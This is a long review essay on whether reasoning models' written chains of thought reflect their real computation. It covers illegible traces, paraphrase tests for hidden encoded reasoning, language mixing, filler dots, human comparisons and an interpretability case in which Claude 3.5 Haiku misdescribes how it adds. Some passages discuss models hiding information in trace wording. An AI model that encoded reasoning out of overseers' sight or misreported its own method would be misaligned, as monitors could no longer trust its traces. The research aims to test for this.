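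Accuracy can also fall just because the trace differs from what the model usually produces. In an exploratory test with Claude, Fabien Roger asked the model to put its thoughts in separate blocks and changed none of the wording. Accuracy on MATH, a standard set of maths problems, dropped by 7%. Caleb Biddulph describes a model that had learned to reason before deciding on loan applications. Its score fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer immediately, which he attributes to confusion rather than the loss of useful reasoning.

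The usual remedy is to edit thousands of traces, train one model on the edited versions and another on the originals, and compare the two. Retraining lets the model adapt to the change, but the model may also learn a different way to reach the answer. The test can therefore show that a model doesn't need the odd text, even if the original model was using it.

### Cutting the trace where it becomes illegible

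The best-known deletion test comes from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* by Arun Jose, who writes online as Jozdien. Jose gave 14 models science questions from GPQA Diamond without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six Claude models. The others were DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller models trained to imitate R1.

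GPT-4o graded the traces in chunks of about 5,000 characters and gave higher scores to less legible text. A chunk that scored 3 might contain some condensed sentences, and anything above 5 was fairly hard to follow. One R1 chunk that scored 5 included the words "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". The question was about a molecule called benzyne, so a chemist could probably guess what "benz Sibelius" meant.

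Every reasoning model Jozdien tested, except the Claude models, sometimes wrote illegible text but returned to normal language for the answer. V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1, almost never wrote illegible text, so Jozdien suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. The traces usually started out legible and became less so.

To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jozdien cut QwQ's traces at the point where a chunk first scored 6 or more. Jozdien then gave another copy of QwQ the legible beginning, with a marker showing that the reasoning had finished, and made it answer at once. The post reports 36% more wrong answers, whereas the paper's abstract reports a 53% drop in accuracy. Both figures could describe the same result. If QwQ originally got 40% of answers right, a 53% drop would leave about 19% right, and wrong answers would rise from 60% to 81%, an increase of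 35%. This is only a plausible reconstruction, because the grading also allowed for partly correct answers.

Jozdien also took 100 answers from QwQ to each question and compared the legible attempts with the illegible ones. The legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others. The average correlation was 0.061, which would explain only about 0.4% of the variation in correctness. Because Jozdien compared attempts at the same question, the tendency to write illegibly on harder questions can't account for the result. However, an attempt that goes badly may run longer and become illegible for that reason, which could hide a benefit of the illegible text.

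The cutting test is weak because it removes everything after the first illegible chunk, including any sensible text. A commenter on the post invented a trace that adds 43, 29, 86 and 12. It reads "43+29 is 72, marinade marinade 72+86 marinade 158" and ends with the right total, 170. The word "marinade" doesn't help with the sum, but if someone cuts the trace before it first appears and makes the model answer, the model has only the 72 to work from and will often get the sum wrong.

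Jozdien repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks remove less of the legible text around the cut, but all the later reasoning is still removed, so they don't solve the problem the commenter raised. The commenter suggested having a capable model delete only the nonsense words instead. Jozdien doubted that any model could do this reliably. In one garbled passage about a chemistry question whose answer was three, the words "leading possibly to three product calculation" appeared in the middle of the nonsense. Jozdien asked a Claude model to explain the passage, but got only a reply that it was confused.

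### What the graders counted as illegible

When nostalgebraist reran Jozdien's R1 questions using the provider Novita instead of Targon, R1 produced far less gibberish. According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, both providers seem to have run R1 in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference. Fully correct answers rose from 36.6% with Targon to 40.5% with Novita. In the Targon data, 42 of the 60 most illegible attempts ended in a wrong answer.

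The rerun undermines only the R1 results, not the cutting test, which used QwQ. Jozdien thinks, without much confidence, that the Qwen results depend less on the provider. The exchange also clarified that illegible text could help compared with stopping early and still be worse than the legible reasoning the model might have written instead. nostalgebraist tested only whether R1 did better with legible reasoning, but suspects that Targon's gibberish was no better than stopping.

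Bernick's *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) reports a separate attempt to reproduce the study. Bernick also used Novita for R1 and found no garbled traces. GPT-4o gave the original traces about the same scores as before, so the grader hadn't changed. But QwQ's traces were about as illegible as in the original study, possibly more so.

However, a high score didn't always mean the text was incoherent. QwQ often switches to Chinese, and its traces were much more likely to get a high score if they contained over 100 Chinese characters. Bernick had another model translate a random sample of the non-English passages, and it rated almost all of them coherent in context. Traces with many second-guessing words, such as "wait" and "hmm", also tended to score higher.

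The least legible R1 trace in Bernick's data, with a score of 5, was about a sequence of chemical reactions. The model worked out which groups attach to which carbon atoms, then tried at great length to work out how they are arranged in three dimensions. Eventually it wrote, "I'm going to give up on absolute configuration." The trace is tedious to read but easy to understand, and many chemistry students will have given up on the same kind of problem.

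If QwQ's scores of 6 and above partly reflect Chinese and hesitation, the cutting test removed ordinary reasoning along with the gibberish. Bernick doesn't establish how much of the removed text was ordinary reasoning. When Bernick had several other models grade the same traces with the same instructions, the grades differed considerably. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* used another grader, Grok 4 Fast, so its legibility scores aren't directly comparable with Jozdien's.

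In a comment on Jozdien's post, Bernick also describes a test that leaves the traces uncut. Bernick gave QwQ a complete trace, sampled several answers, and compared their accuracy with QwQ's usual accuracy on that question. More illegible traces led to more right answers, but the effect disappeared once Bernick controlled for length. This suggests that longer reasoning was helping, rather than illegibility itself. But the legibility scores are unreliable, so the test may have missed a real effect.

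### Rewording traces and retraining on them

The most careful rewording experiment used traces that were already in normal English. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choice of wording or layout contained hidden extra reasoning. For example, a model could use a numbered list to store one fact and a bulleted list to store another. Rewording the text at random would destroy such a code.

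Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword 10,000 traces in which an early version of the model had solved a maths problem. He then trained one copy of the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on the reworded traces and another on the originals. The two copies were almost equally accurate on 1,500 attempts at MATH problems.

The rewording sometimes changed the meaning. In one trace, the model quickly found the cosecant of 330 degrees, which is −2, then wrote "Actually, hang on" and checked it several more times. The reworded version replaced "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong", although nothing was wrong. The model trained on the reworded traces learned to reject correct steps in the same words, but its accuracy held up.

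The controls show that the content of the traces mattered. Models did badly when trained on empty traces, and a smaller base model did badly when trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. In the same smaller model, dropping 5% of the words at random reduced accuracy slightly, and dropping 20% reduced it much more. Accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the words were dropped from original or reworded traces, as one would expect if the original traces contained no code that missing words would easily disrupt.

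Some of the hidden code might survive rewording, for instance if the paraphraser turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into a numbered one. Roger thought it safe to assume that rewording had broken at least a fifth of any such code. Breaking all of it would then lower the score by at most five times the measured gap, or about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of roughly 1.4. By comparison, having a trace raised the score by more than 50 points. Roger would be much more worried by a gap of 5 points, because the possible loss would then be 25 points, about half the benefit of the trace. He calls the argument a rough sketch. The random error on each score was about 1 point, so even the gap of 1.4 is uncertain.

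Rewording also can't remove a code that depends on meaning. Jozdien pointed out in the discussion that a model could use respectable reasons to talk itself into an answer it already favoured, as people do, and a paraphrase would keep those reasons. Another commenter noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might share habits with the model whose traces it was rewording. Roger thought it very unlikely that Sonnet could recognise and preserve the newer model's code, but agreed that other paraphrasers would be worth trying.

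The experiment shows that a reasoning model's written steps can be essential even when their exact wording is not. It can't show what phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" do, because these traces contained none.

### Forcing a model to stay in one language

Language mixing is easier to test than gibberish because it is clear what the plain version would look like. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied an early version of QwQ on 500 maths problems in Chinese and English. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese questions, averaging about seven switches per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to English questions.

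To stop the mixing, they blocked every token in the unwanted language, so the model had to choose among the rest. For example, a model writing in Chinese about dividing by zero might give the English word "undefined" a probability of 0.7, 无意义 ("meaningless") 0.2, and 未定义 ("not defined", or "not defined yet") 0.1. With English blocked, the probabilities of the two Chinese terms rise to two thirds and one third. The model will then usually write "meaningless", which is vaguer than "undefined".

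Restricting the model to Chinese on Chinese questions lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0017). On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, however, the model did better when it could use only Chinese. Li and colleagues think switching to English hurt its accuracy on these questions because it had seen most questions of this kind in Chinese. They also trained a small program to predict which switches would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points.

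Most of the switches would make sense to a bilingual person. The model uses English for terms such as "polynomial long division", perhaps because it learned the English term better. It also writes "wait a minute" in Chinese text, probably because it learned to check its work from English examples. Sometimes it changes language completely when it gets stuck, but often still fails to solve the problem. These habits sometimes help and sometimes hurt, but none of them requires an unfamiliar way of solving problems.

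Other studies suggest that the effect depends mainly on how well the model reasons in the language it must use. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. This may be consistent with the 5.6-point loss. A model that would otherwise reason in one of its weaker languages may gain from switching to a stronger one, whereas QwQ lost access to the English it relied on.

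*When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) used prompts instead of blocked tokens to control the reasoning language. Stronger instructions raised the share of traces in the user's language from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell. Larger models lost less accuracy, and reasoning in English consistently gave the best results, even for questions in other languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) concludes that such control works only if the model can already sustain long reasoning in the target language.

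These tests gave the model no time to adapt, so part of the loss may come from the restriction itself. DeepSeek did allow for adaptation by rewarding consistent language during R1's training, and performance fell only slightly. But mixing languages can help even after training. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), researchers trained models to reason mostly in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. This usually worked better than reasoning entirely in either language. The mundane reason seems to be that a model translating a Korean question into English makes small mistakes, which accumulate as it retains less of the original wording.

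### Traces about the wrong problem

The content of the trace mattered a great deal in Roger's experiment. *Beyond Semantics*, a paper from a group at Arizona State University, found the opposite in a much simpler setting. The group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A program can check every step of the trace for a maze, which it can't do for a science question.

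The training traces came from A*, a standard search method. For each cell, A* adds the number of steps from the start to an estimate of the number left to the goal. The estimate counts the rows and columns between the cell and the goal and ignores walls. For example, a cell three steps from the start, and four columns and two rows from the goal, has a total of 3 + 6 = 9. A* always explores the cell with the lowest total next. Each line of the trace records a cell that A* has discovered or finished with, followed by the cell's number of steps from the start and its estimate.

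A model trained on correct traces did much better than one trained only on solutions, but it often wrote an invalid trace and then gave a correct path. The researchers then paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and often better on kinds of maze they had not seen in training.

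Reinforcement learning made the solutions more accurate but did not consistently make the traces more valid, and sometimes made them less valid. Trace length was also only weakly related to how hard the maze was. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from having a consistent pattern to fit, regardless of what the pattern means.

This is good evidence that a trace can look like a well-known algorithm without recording how the model found the answer. It is weaker evidence about o3 or Claude. The maze models had half a billion parameters and had never seen ordinary text, so they had no basis for treating a trace as an argument. Training on mismatched traces also encouraged them to ignore the content. Claude's base model had learned from a great deal of human writing, in which a calculation usually leads to the result below it. The maze result therefore shows what training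 can produce, but Roger's controls are a better guide to how a large model uses a maths trace.

### Rows of dots

If a model improves when it writes text with no content, the extra forward passes must be helping. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by replacing models' reasoning with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest real trace for each question. Early tests of this kind found no benefit for commercial models, according to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026).

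In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and Merrill (2024) showed that dots can help in principle by training small networks to solve two hard algorithmic tasks with dots in place of reasoning. The same networks failed when they had to answer immediately. They learned to use the dots only with detailed supervision, so a model would be unlikely to learn this by accident.

Dots suit problems that divide into many small independent checks. Suppose someone wants to know whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero. In logical notation, the claim is

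$$\exists i\,\exists j\,\exists k\;(x_i + x_j + x_k = 0)$$

There are 161,700 ways to choose three different numbers, and each can be checked independently, so a network can spread the checks over many dots. Pfau and Merrill describe which problems benefit by how deeply their "there exists" and "for all" statements are nested. This problem has three levels. Dots help less in a long calculation because they can't record intermediate results for later lines to use.

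More recent models can benefit from filler without special training. Claude Opus 4.5 got a modest benefit from filler in its prompt, and *Reading Between the Dots* reports similar gains across several tasks, models and kinds of filler. The gains grew as the filler got longer, then levelled off and shrank. Odd text, such as a dozen repetitions of "disclaim" by o3, might therefore help only in the way that dots would. Researchers who delete such text and see accuracy fall should check whether the same number of dots would restore it.

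Roger's counting test fits this account. His smaller base model did no better after counting to 3,000 than when it answered directly, even though counting gave it many extra tokens. This is probably because solving MATH problems often requires one result before the next step can begin.

### The missing experiment on o3

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would test o3's strangest passages directly. Researchers would make four versions of several thousand o3 traces: the original, one with the odd words deleted, one with those words replaced by dots, and one with them translated into plain English. They would then train copies of the same base model on each version and compare the results. Biddulph proposed much of this design, including the dots, in the comments on Jozdien's post.

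Roger and Jozdien disagreed about how a similar test would turn out. For the models in Jozdien's study, Roger was 90% confident that deleting the illegible content and retraining would reduce performance by no more than 3%, and thought that careful editing could keep the loss below 1%. Jozdien expected a loss of more than 3% wherever traces were at least as illegible as o3's usually are, but a smaller loss than in the cutting test. Jozdien planned to run the experiment but never did.

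The translation would be the hardest part. A translator that doesn't recognize that "watchers" can mean graders may delete something useful. A very capable translator may instead solve the question itself and add its own reasoning to the translation. The retrained model would then do well even if the original passage had been nonsense. To guard against this, researchers could hide the question from the translator, or have it translate passages from failed attempts and check that the translations keep the mistakes.

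OpenAI doesn't release o3's raw traces, so outsiders can't run the experiment on the passages that started the argument. They could run it on QwQ, whose illegible text Bernick reproduced, if they first exclude the coherent Chinese and the ordinary hesitation. But QwQ's gibberish may have a different cause from o3's, so a result for one might not hold for the other.

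## How the models' steps compare with human problem solving

A trace that makes sense when reworded in plain English can still describe a procedure that no person uses. To find out whether people take similar steps, researchers have given models and volunteers the same problems and compared how long they took, where they made mistakes and how they organised the work.

### Trace length and human response times

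In the best-known comparison, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues timed volunteers on seven types of problem and counted the tokens in the models' traces. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. People spent the most time, and models the most tokens, on the ARC challenge, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

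*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between the length of DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces and human response times. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across types. Within a type, then, response times account for about a third of the variation in trace length. The correlation across types is based on only seven averages.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the procedures were the same. Suppose two people look up names in alphabetical lists of 8, 64 and 1,024 names. One reads from the top and gets through about 4, 32 and 512 names on average. The other checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the name and repeats, which takes about 3, 6 and 10 steps. If we take logarithms of both sets of numbers, as Hu and Wang do with tokens and seconds, the correlation is 0.99. Yet from the shortest list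 to the longest, the first person's effort rises 128-fold and the second's just over threefold, a difference that the correlation doesn't measure.

Hu and Wang summarise related objections from critics of de Varda's study. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that similar behaviour doesn't show a shared mechanism. Vankov and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for "2 + 2 = ?", so they suspected that trace length partly reflected a learned tendency to be wordy.

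De Varda and colleagues replied that the alignment holds at the rational level, not the algorithmic one, meaning that people and models spend their effort in similar places but may not take the same steps. People do seem to ration effort sensibly. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players, especially strong ones, thought longer in positions where extra thinking was more useful. Any system trained to get right answers might show the same pattern, whatever procedure it uses.

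Hu and Wang's own experiment bears more directly on procedure, because it compared sums that require carrying, such as 16 + 27, with sums that don't, such as 12 + 27. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problems used digits (p = 0.007), but not when the numbers were spelled out as words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B's traces also showed a clear carrying effect only for digits. Hu and Wang ran this model and a smaller version at three effort settings as well. The alignment with human times hardly changed, but neither did the length of the arithmetic traces, so that part of the test was weak.

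Carrying is a step in column addition. Someone who counted up from 16 one at a time would take longer with bigger numbers, but a carry would not affect their time. So the result is modest evidence that the model's written steps follow column addition, the method taught in school. The evidence would be stronger if the smaller model had clearly shown the same pattern.

Hu and Wang also describe an earlier study of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a stronger model's traces. The students still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for their teachers. The students copied their teachers' style but not how much the teachers wrote on each problem. This suggests that human-like effort comes from learning which problems need more work, and that learning to write human-sounding text doesn't automatically produce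 it.

The match between effort and difficulty also has exceptions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on research in which models reasoned for longer on some easy problems than on harder ones. Similarly, when researchers asked R1 to draw with keyboard characters, it wrote about 9,000 characters per response for single objects, such as a dog or a house, but only 7,200 for combinations, such as a dog crossed with a shark.

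### Slow mistakes and shared mistakes

Averaging all attempts at each problem can hide differences between right and wrong attempts. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds on an easy problem and 60 on a hard one when answering correctly, but 15 and 40 when answering incorrectly. A model uses 400 and 2,000 tokens when it is right, and 700 and 3,500 when it is wrong. The person's average time and the model's average token count will correlate because both are higher for the hard problem, even though the person takes less time on wrong answers than on right ones and the model uses more tokens on them.

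Wang (2026) compared five reasoning models with people in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. All five models used more tokens on harder problems, just as people spent more time on them. But on the same problem, the models used more tokens when they failed than when they succeeded, whereas people spent less time on the attempts they got wrong.

The rule for when to stop is part of a problem-solving procedure, so a difference in when models and people stop is a real difference in how they solve problems. It may only reflect incentives, though. Someone who is stuck or bored in a psychology experiment can guess and move on. A model that gets the same reward for a right answer after 500 tokens or 5,000 has no incentive to stop early. A person with a large prize at stake and no time limit might also persist.

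Shared mistakes are better evidence about procedure than shared difficulty is, because a mistake can reveal which step went wrong. If a child says that 16 + 27 is 33, they probably added the columns and forgot the carry. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) looked at problems that involve finding the best explanation of some facts. People and models tended to make similar errors and to spend more effort on the same problems. In all three models tested, effort matched people's more closely when the model could explore several lines of reasoning.

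Arthur chose these problems because their form doesn't show how hard they are. A model could spend more tokens on a long syllogism just because it is long, but an explanation problem gives it no such cue. Similar errors could still have another source, since models learn from text that contains people's mistakes, and some wrong explanations are tempting to anyone who reads the question.

### Confusing sentences and repeated checking

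Some sentences are hard to read even though every word is familiar. In "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", most readers first take the memo to be what the secretary typed, then reach "neared" and have to start again. Psychologists who study language call this a garden-path sentence because it leads the reader the wrong way.

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave R1 114 sentences of this kind with a question about each, such as whether the secretary typed the memo (not necessarily). They also gave it easier versions, with the two halves of each sentence swapped. In most pairs, the trace for the garden-path version was longer, typically by 200 to 300 tokens. Traces also tended to be longer for sentences on which people had done worse, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between trace length and human accuracy.

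However, the correlation was −0.60 for the easier versions, so it can't depend on the garden-path effect alone. The people tested also had only five seconds to answer, while R1 had no time limit.

The second test used 48 comparative illusions, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did." People often accept a sentence like this before noticing that it compares a number of girls with one boy. R1's traces were over 1,000 tokens longer for these than for matching sentences that made sense. But even the sensible sentences often took about 1,000 tokens, and some took around 3,000, though a reader needs no deliberation to understand "More girls graduated from high school last year than boys did."

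The text of the traces was less human-like than their relative lengths. For one of the easy sentences, R1's trace contained a long argument about whether the verb was transitive (took an object). English speakers can understand such a sentence without knowing what "transitive" means. A linguist might analyse the sentence this way, so the procedure is human, but people don't use it when reading.

R1's drawings had a similar problem. When Marjanović and colleagues asked for a sequence of pictures of two pool balls colliding, R1 wrote velocity vectors and split them into components. The equations were usually correct, but the pictures were usually wrong. A physicist could have written the equations, but most people would imagine the balls moving and draw that. R1 also tended to start over instead of improving its last draft, and the final picture often didn't match any of the drafts, in which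 case the trace doesn't show how the model produced it.

Marjanović and colleagues also compared the order of R1's steps with the stages psychologists use to describe human problem solving. They divided 400 traces into parts with help from GPT-4o and checked the output. R1 usually restated the problem, broke it into pieces, reached a provisional answer, reconsidered it one or more times and then settled on an answer. People go through similar stages, but they often begin with a quick guess or make a plan before carrying it out. R1 seldom guessed first, and it planned as it went.

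The models' steps differed from human problem solving mainly in checking. One problem asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together and rotations count as the same. Treating the three as a block leaves six things to arrange around the table, which can be done in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. The three can sit in six orders within the block, so the answer is 720.

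R1 found 720 early in its trace. It then held Pierre's seat fixed and put Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, which gave 2 × 120 = 240. This left out the arrangements with Pierre at either end of the trio, which add another 480. R1 returned to 240 in its thirteenth round of checking and got 480 by another route in the twentieth. Students make this kind of mistake, and comparing two methods is a sensible way to catch it. But few students would do twenty rounds of checking without working out why the two methods disagreed.

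Marjanović and colleagues call R1's repetitive reasoning "rumination", and they found more of it on harder maths problems. They don't think it works like human self-monitoring, because R1 kept rechecking things it had just declared correct. Instructions about reasoning length also had little effect on R1. On problems from a hard maths competition, it wrote about 8,000 tokens whether the prompt specified 1,000 or 32,000.

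Some of the resemblance to human steps may come from the examples DeepSeek used in training. R1's training included filtered examples of reasoning, some of which people had corrected by hand, so its steps may reflect what DeepSeek thought good reasoning looked like. R1-Zero also learned to reconsider its work, even though it had no such examples before reinforcement learning. But its base model had already been trained on plenty of human problem solving.

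### How people and models organise their work

Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared traces on a much larger scale. According to The Decoder, they analysed 171,485 traces from 17 models and 54 records of people thinking aloud. The problems ranged from maths to political and medical dilemmas. The researchers labelled each passage with the elements of reasoning it contained, from a list of 28 that included setting a goal, breaking a problem into parts, noticing uncertainty and working backwards.

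On well-defined problems, such as textbook maths, the models used a fairly wide mix of these elements. On open-ended problems, they mostly worked forward from the facts step by step, with simple checks. The Decoder reports that successful solutions to open-ended problems tended to involve more levels of organisation, working backwards from the goal and sometimes redefining the problem. These patterns were far more common in the human records than in the models' traces.

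The study measures procedure more directly than trace length does, because it looks at which steps occur and how they fit together. But its 54 human records, spread over many kinds of problem, can't show the range of ways people work. Think-aloud records also tend to make thought look tidier than it is, which may exaggerate the difference between people and models.

Kargupta and colleagues took all 28 elements from studies of human thinking, so they couldn't have found a kind of step that people don't have. They found instead that models choose among these steps differently than people do. Working through an ethical dilemma one fact at a time may be a poor method, but plenty of people do it. The researchers also found that prompting models to follow the structure of successful solutions could improve their results on complex problems, which suggests that the models could already take the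 missing steps but often didn't.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new procedures

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use methods it learned from human text, its procedures should stay mostly human. If it creates new methods, the model's procedures could become less like people's as training continues. Researchers usually study this by comparing the model after reinforcement learning with its base model.

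The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second.

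| | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first problem | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Base model, second problem | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Base model, average | 16% | 58% | 93% |
| Trained model, first problem | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained model, second problem | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained model, average | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model looks nearly three times as good as the base model with one attempt but falls well behind it with 100, because training made one method reliable and eliminated a rarer one that sometimes worked.

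Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in several families of models, on problems in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models did better with many. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities came from their base models and were limited by them. By contrast, distillation could teach a student model patterns of reasoning from its teacher that its own base model lacked.

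Part of the base models' success could be luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test for models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a maths attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts. But guessing doesn't explain the coding results well, since a random program almost never passes its tests.

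Another reply is that most studies stop training too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some maths tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model did no better, or did worse, when given many attempts. Both findings could therefore be right, for different problems.

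Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names that it couldn't have learned from the internet. For example, one operation might reverse a word and another might double its last letter, which would turn "cat" into "tac" and then "tacc". They rewarded the model for correctly applying two operations in a row. It learned to combine pairs it hadn't practised together and could handle longer chains. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

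The dispute continued in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position from Yue and colleagues for training that presents problems in a planned order. The order could matter because if all eight of a model's attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of 5%. It will find the solution about once in 8,000 attempts. If training on easier problems first raises the probability of the first two steps to 90% each, it will find the solution about once in 25 attempts.

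In this example, every update selects something the model already does occasionally, but the final solution is one the base model would almost never have produced. This also weakens the argument from probability, because each step of a text can be fairly probable under the base model while the whole text is extremely improbable. If a solution has 50 steps and the base model would take each with a probability of 50%, the chance of the whole sequence is less than one in a thousand trillion.

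Reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of old steps, so selecting existing behavior and creating new behavior may not be alternatives. Whether the result is human-like depends partly on what the steps are. A person who knows how to reverse a word and double a letter can learn to do one after the other. The best evidence so far that models gain new skills involves combinations like this, and it comes mostly from small models. Outsiders can't compare most leading models with their base versions, which developers seldom release.

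### Longer work and new methods

A model can also solve a problem in a way that no person would, just because it can do more work. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Nobody could comfortably have done all the checking by hand, and some mathematicians disliked the proof for that reason. But Appel and Haken had devised the method, and a person could check any one of the cases, so the computer surpassed people only in the amount of work it did.

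R1's twenty rounds of checking are similar, although less useful. Making many separate attempts is also similar. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one long attempt at a formal proof with several short ones that skipped the reasoning trace. The long attempts solved 34.8% of a problem set called MiniF2F using about 744,000 tokens in total, while the short ones solved 36.4% using about 190,000. A program checks these proofs, so it can pick out the successful attempt.

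People also solve problems by trying things until one works, but they can't make dozens of fresh attempts at the same problem because they remember the earlier ones. A model that starts again with an empty trace has no memory of its last attempt. Its repeated attempts are more like those of a class of students who work separately and then hand in whichever proof is correct.

A large enough difference in quantity can still change which method is best. Listing all 120 orders in the puzzle about five events would waste a person's afternoon, but it takes a model only a few thousand tokens. Training may therefore favour exhaustive methods that people know but avoid. A person checking the work could follow any line of the list, but would need a program to check a list of a million. A better explanation of the concepts wouldn't help, because the practical problem would be length.

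### What this does to the starting odds

The earlier example of updating on an odd trace began with a 20% probability that the model's procedure was non-human. The comparisons of trace length should lower that only a little. If 90% of human-like procedures and 70% of non-human ones would produce a similar pattern of difficulty, the probability falls from 20% to 16%. The carrying effect and the shared errors deserve more weight because fewer non-human procedures would produce them, but they come from simple tasks.

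The evidence from training matters more, and it varies by problem. If the base model sometimes solves a problem by a familiar method, reinforcement learning will usually find that method first and make it more common. For such problems, which include most school maths and routine programming, 5% seems a more reasonable starting probability than 20%. An odd trace with a Bayes factor of 1.2 would then raise the probability only to 6%. Even a Bayes factor of 20, which nobody has shown to be justified for odd style, would raise it only to about 51%.

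The 5% figure doesn't apply to a problem that the base model never solves and the trained model solves only after long training. Training must have built something in that case, and studies of small models combining known operations can't show what a much larger model would build. Very long traces also need separate treatment, because length alone can make familiar steps look alien. For a hard research problem that no person has solved, even the 20% figure could be too low, but there are no human solutions to compare with the model's.

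## What the network computes beneath the text

Comparing written steps treats each line of a trace as one step, but a line such as "36 + 59 = 95" can look ordinary even if the network computes the sum by a method that no school teaches.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model answers at once, without writing out any steps. Inside it, two paths run in parallel. One adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" and estimates a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits. The model has memorised, as many people have, that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

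Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The same paths were active in this conversation as when the model was given only the sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do them through whatever adjustments gave right answers.

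To find the paths, the researchers first trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, because a single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. The substitute contains 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers then worked out which features influenced which others on a particular prompt. The substitute only approximates Haiku, so they tested the resulting hypothesis by changing features in the real model.

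For this sum, researchers at Anthropic suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91, so the account is incomplete.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also works outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature does the adding. However, their method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

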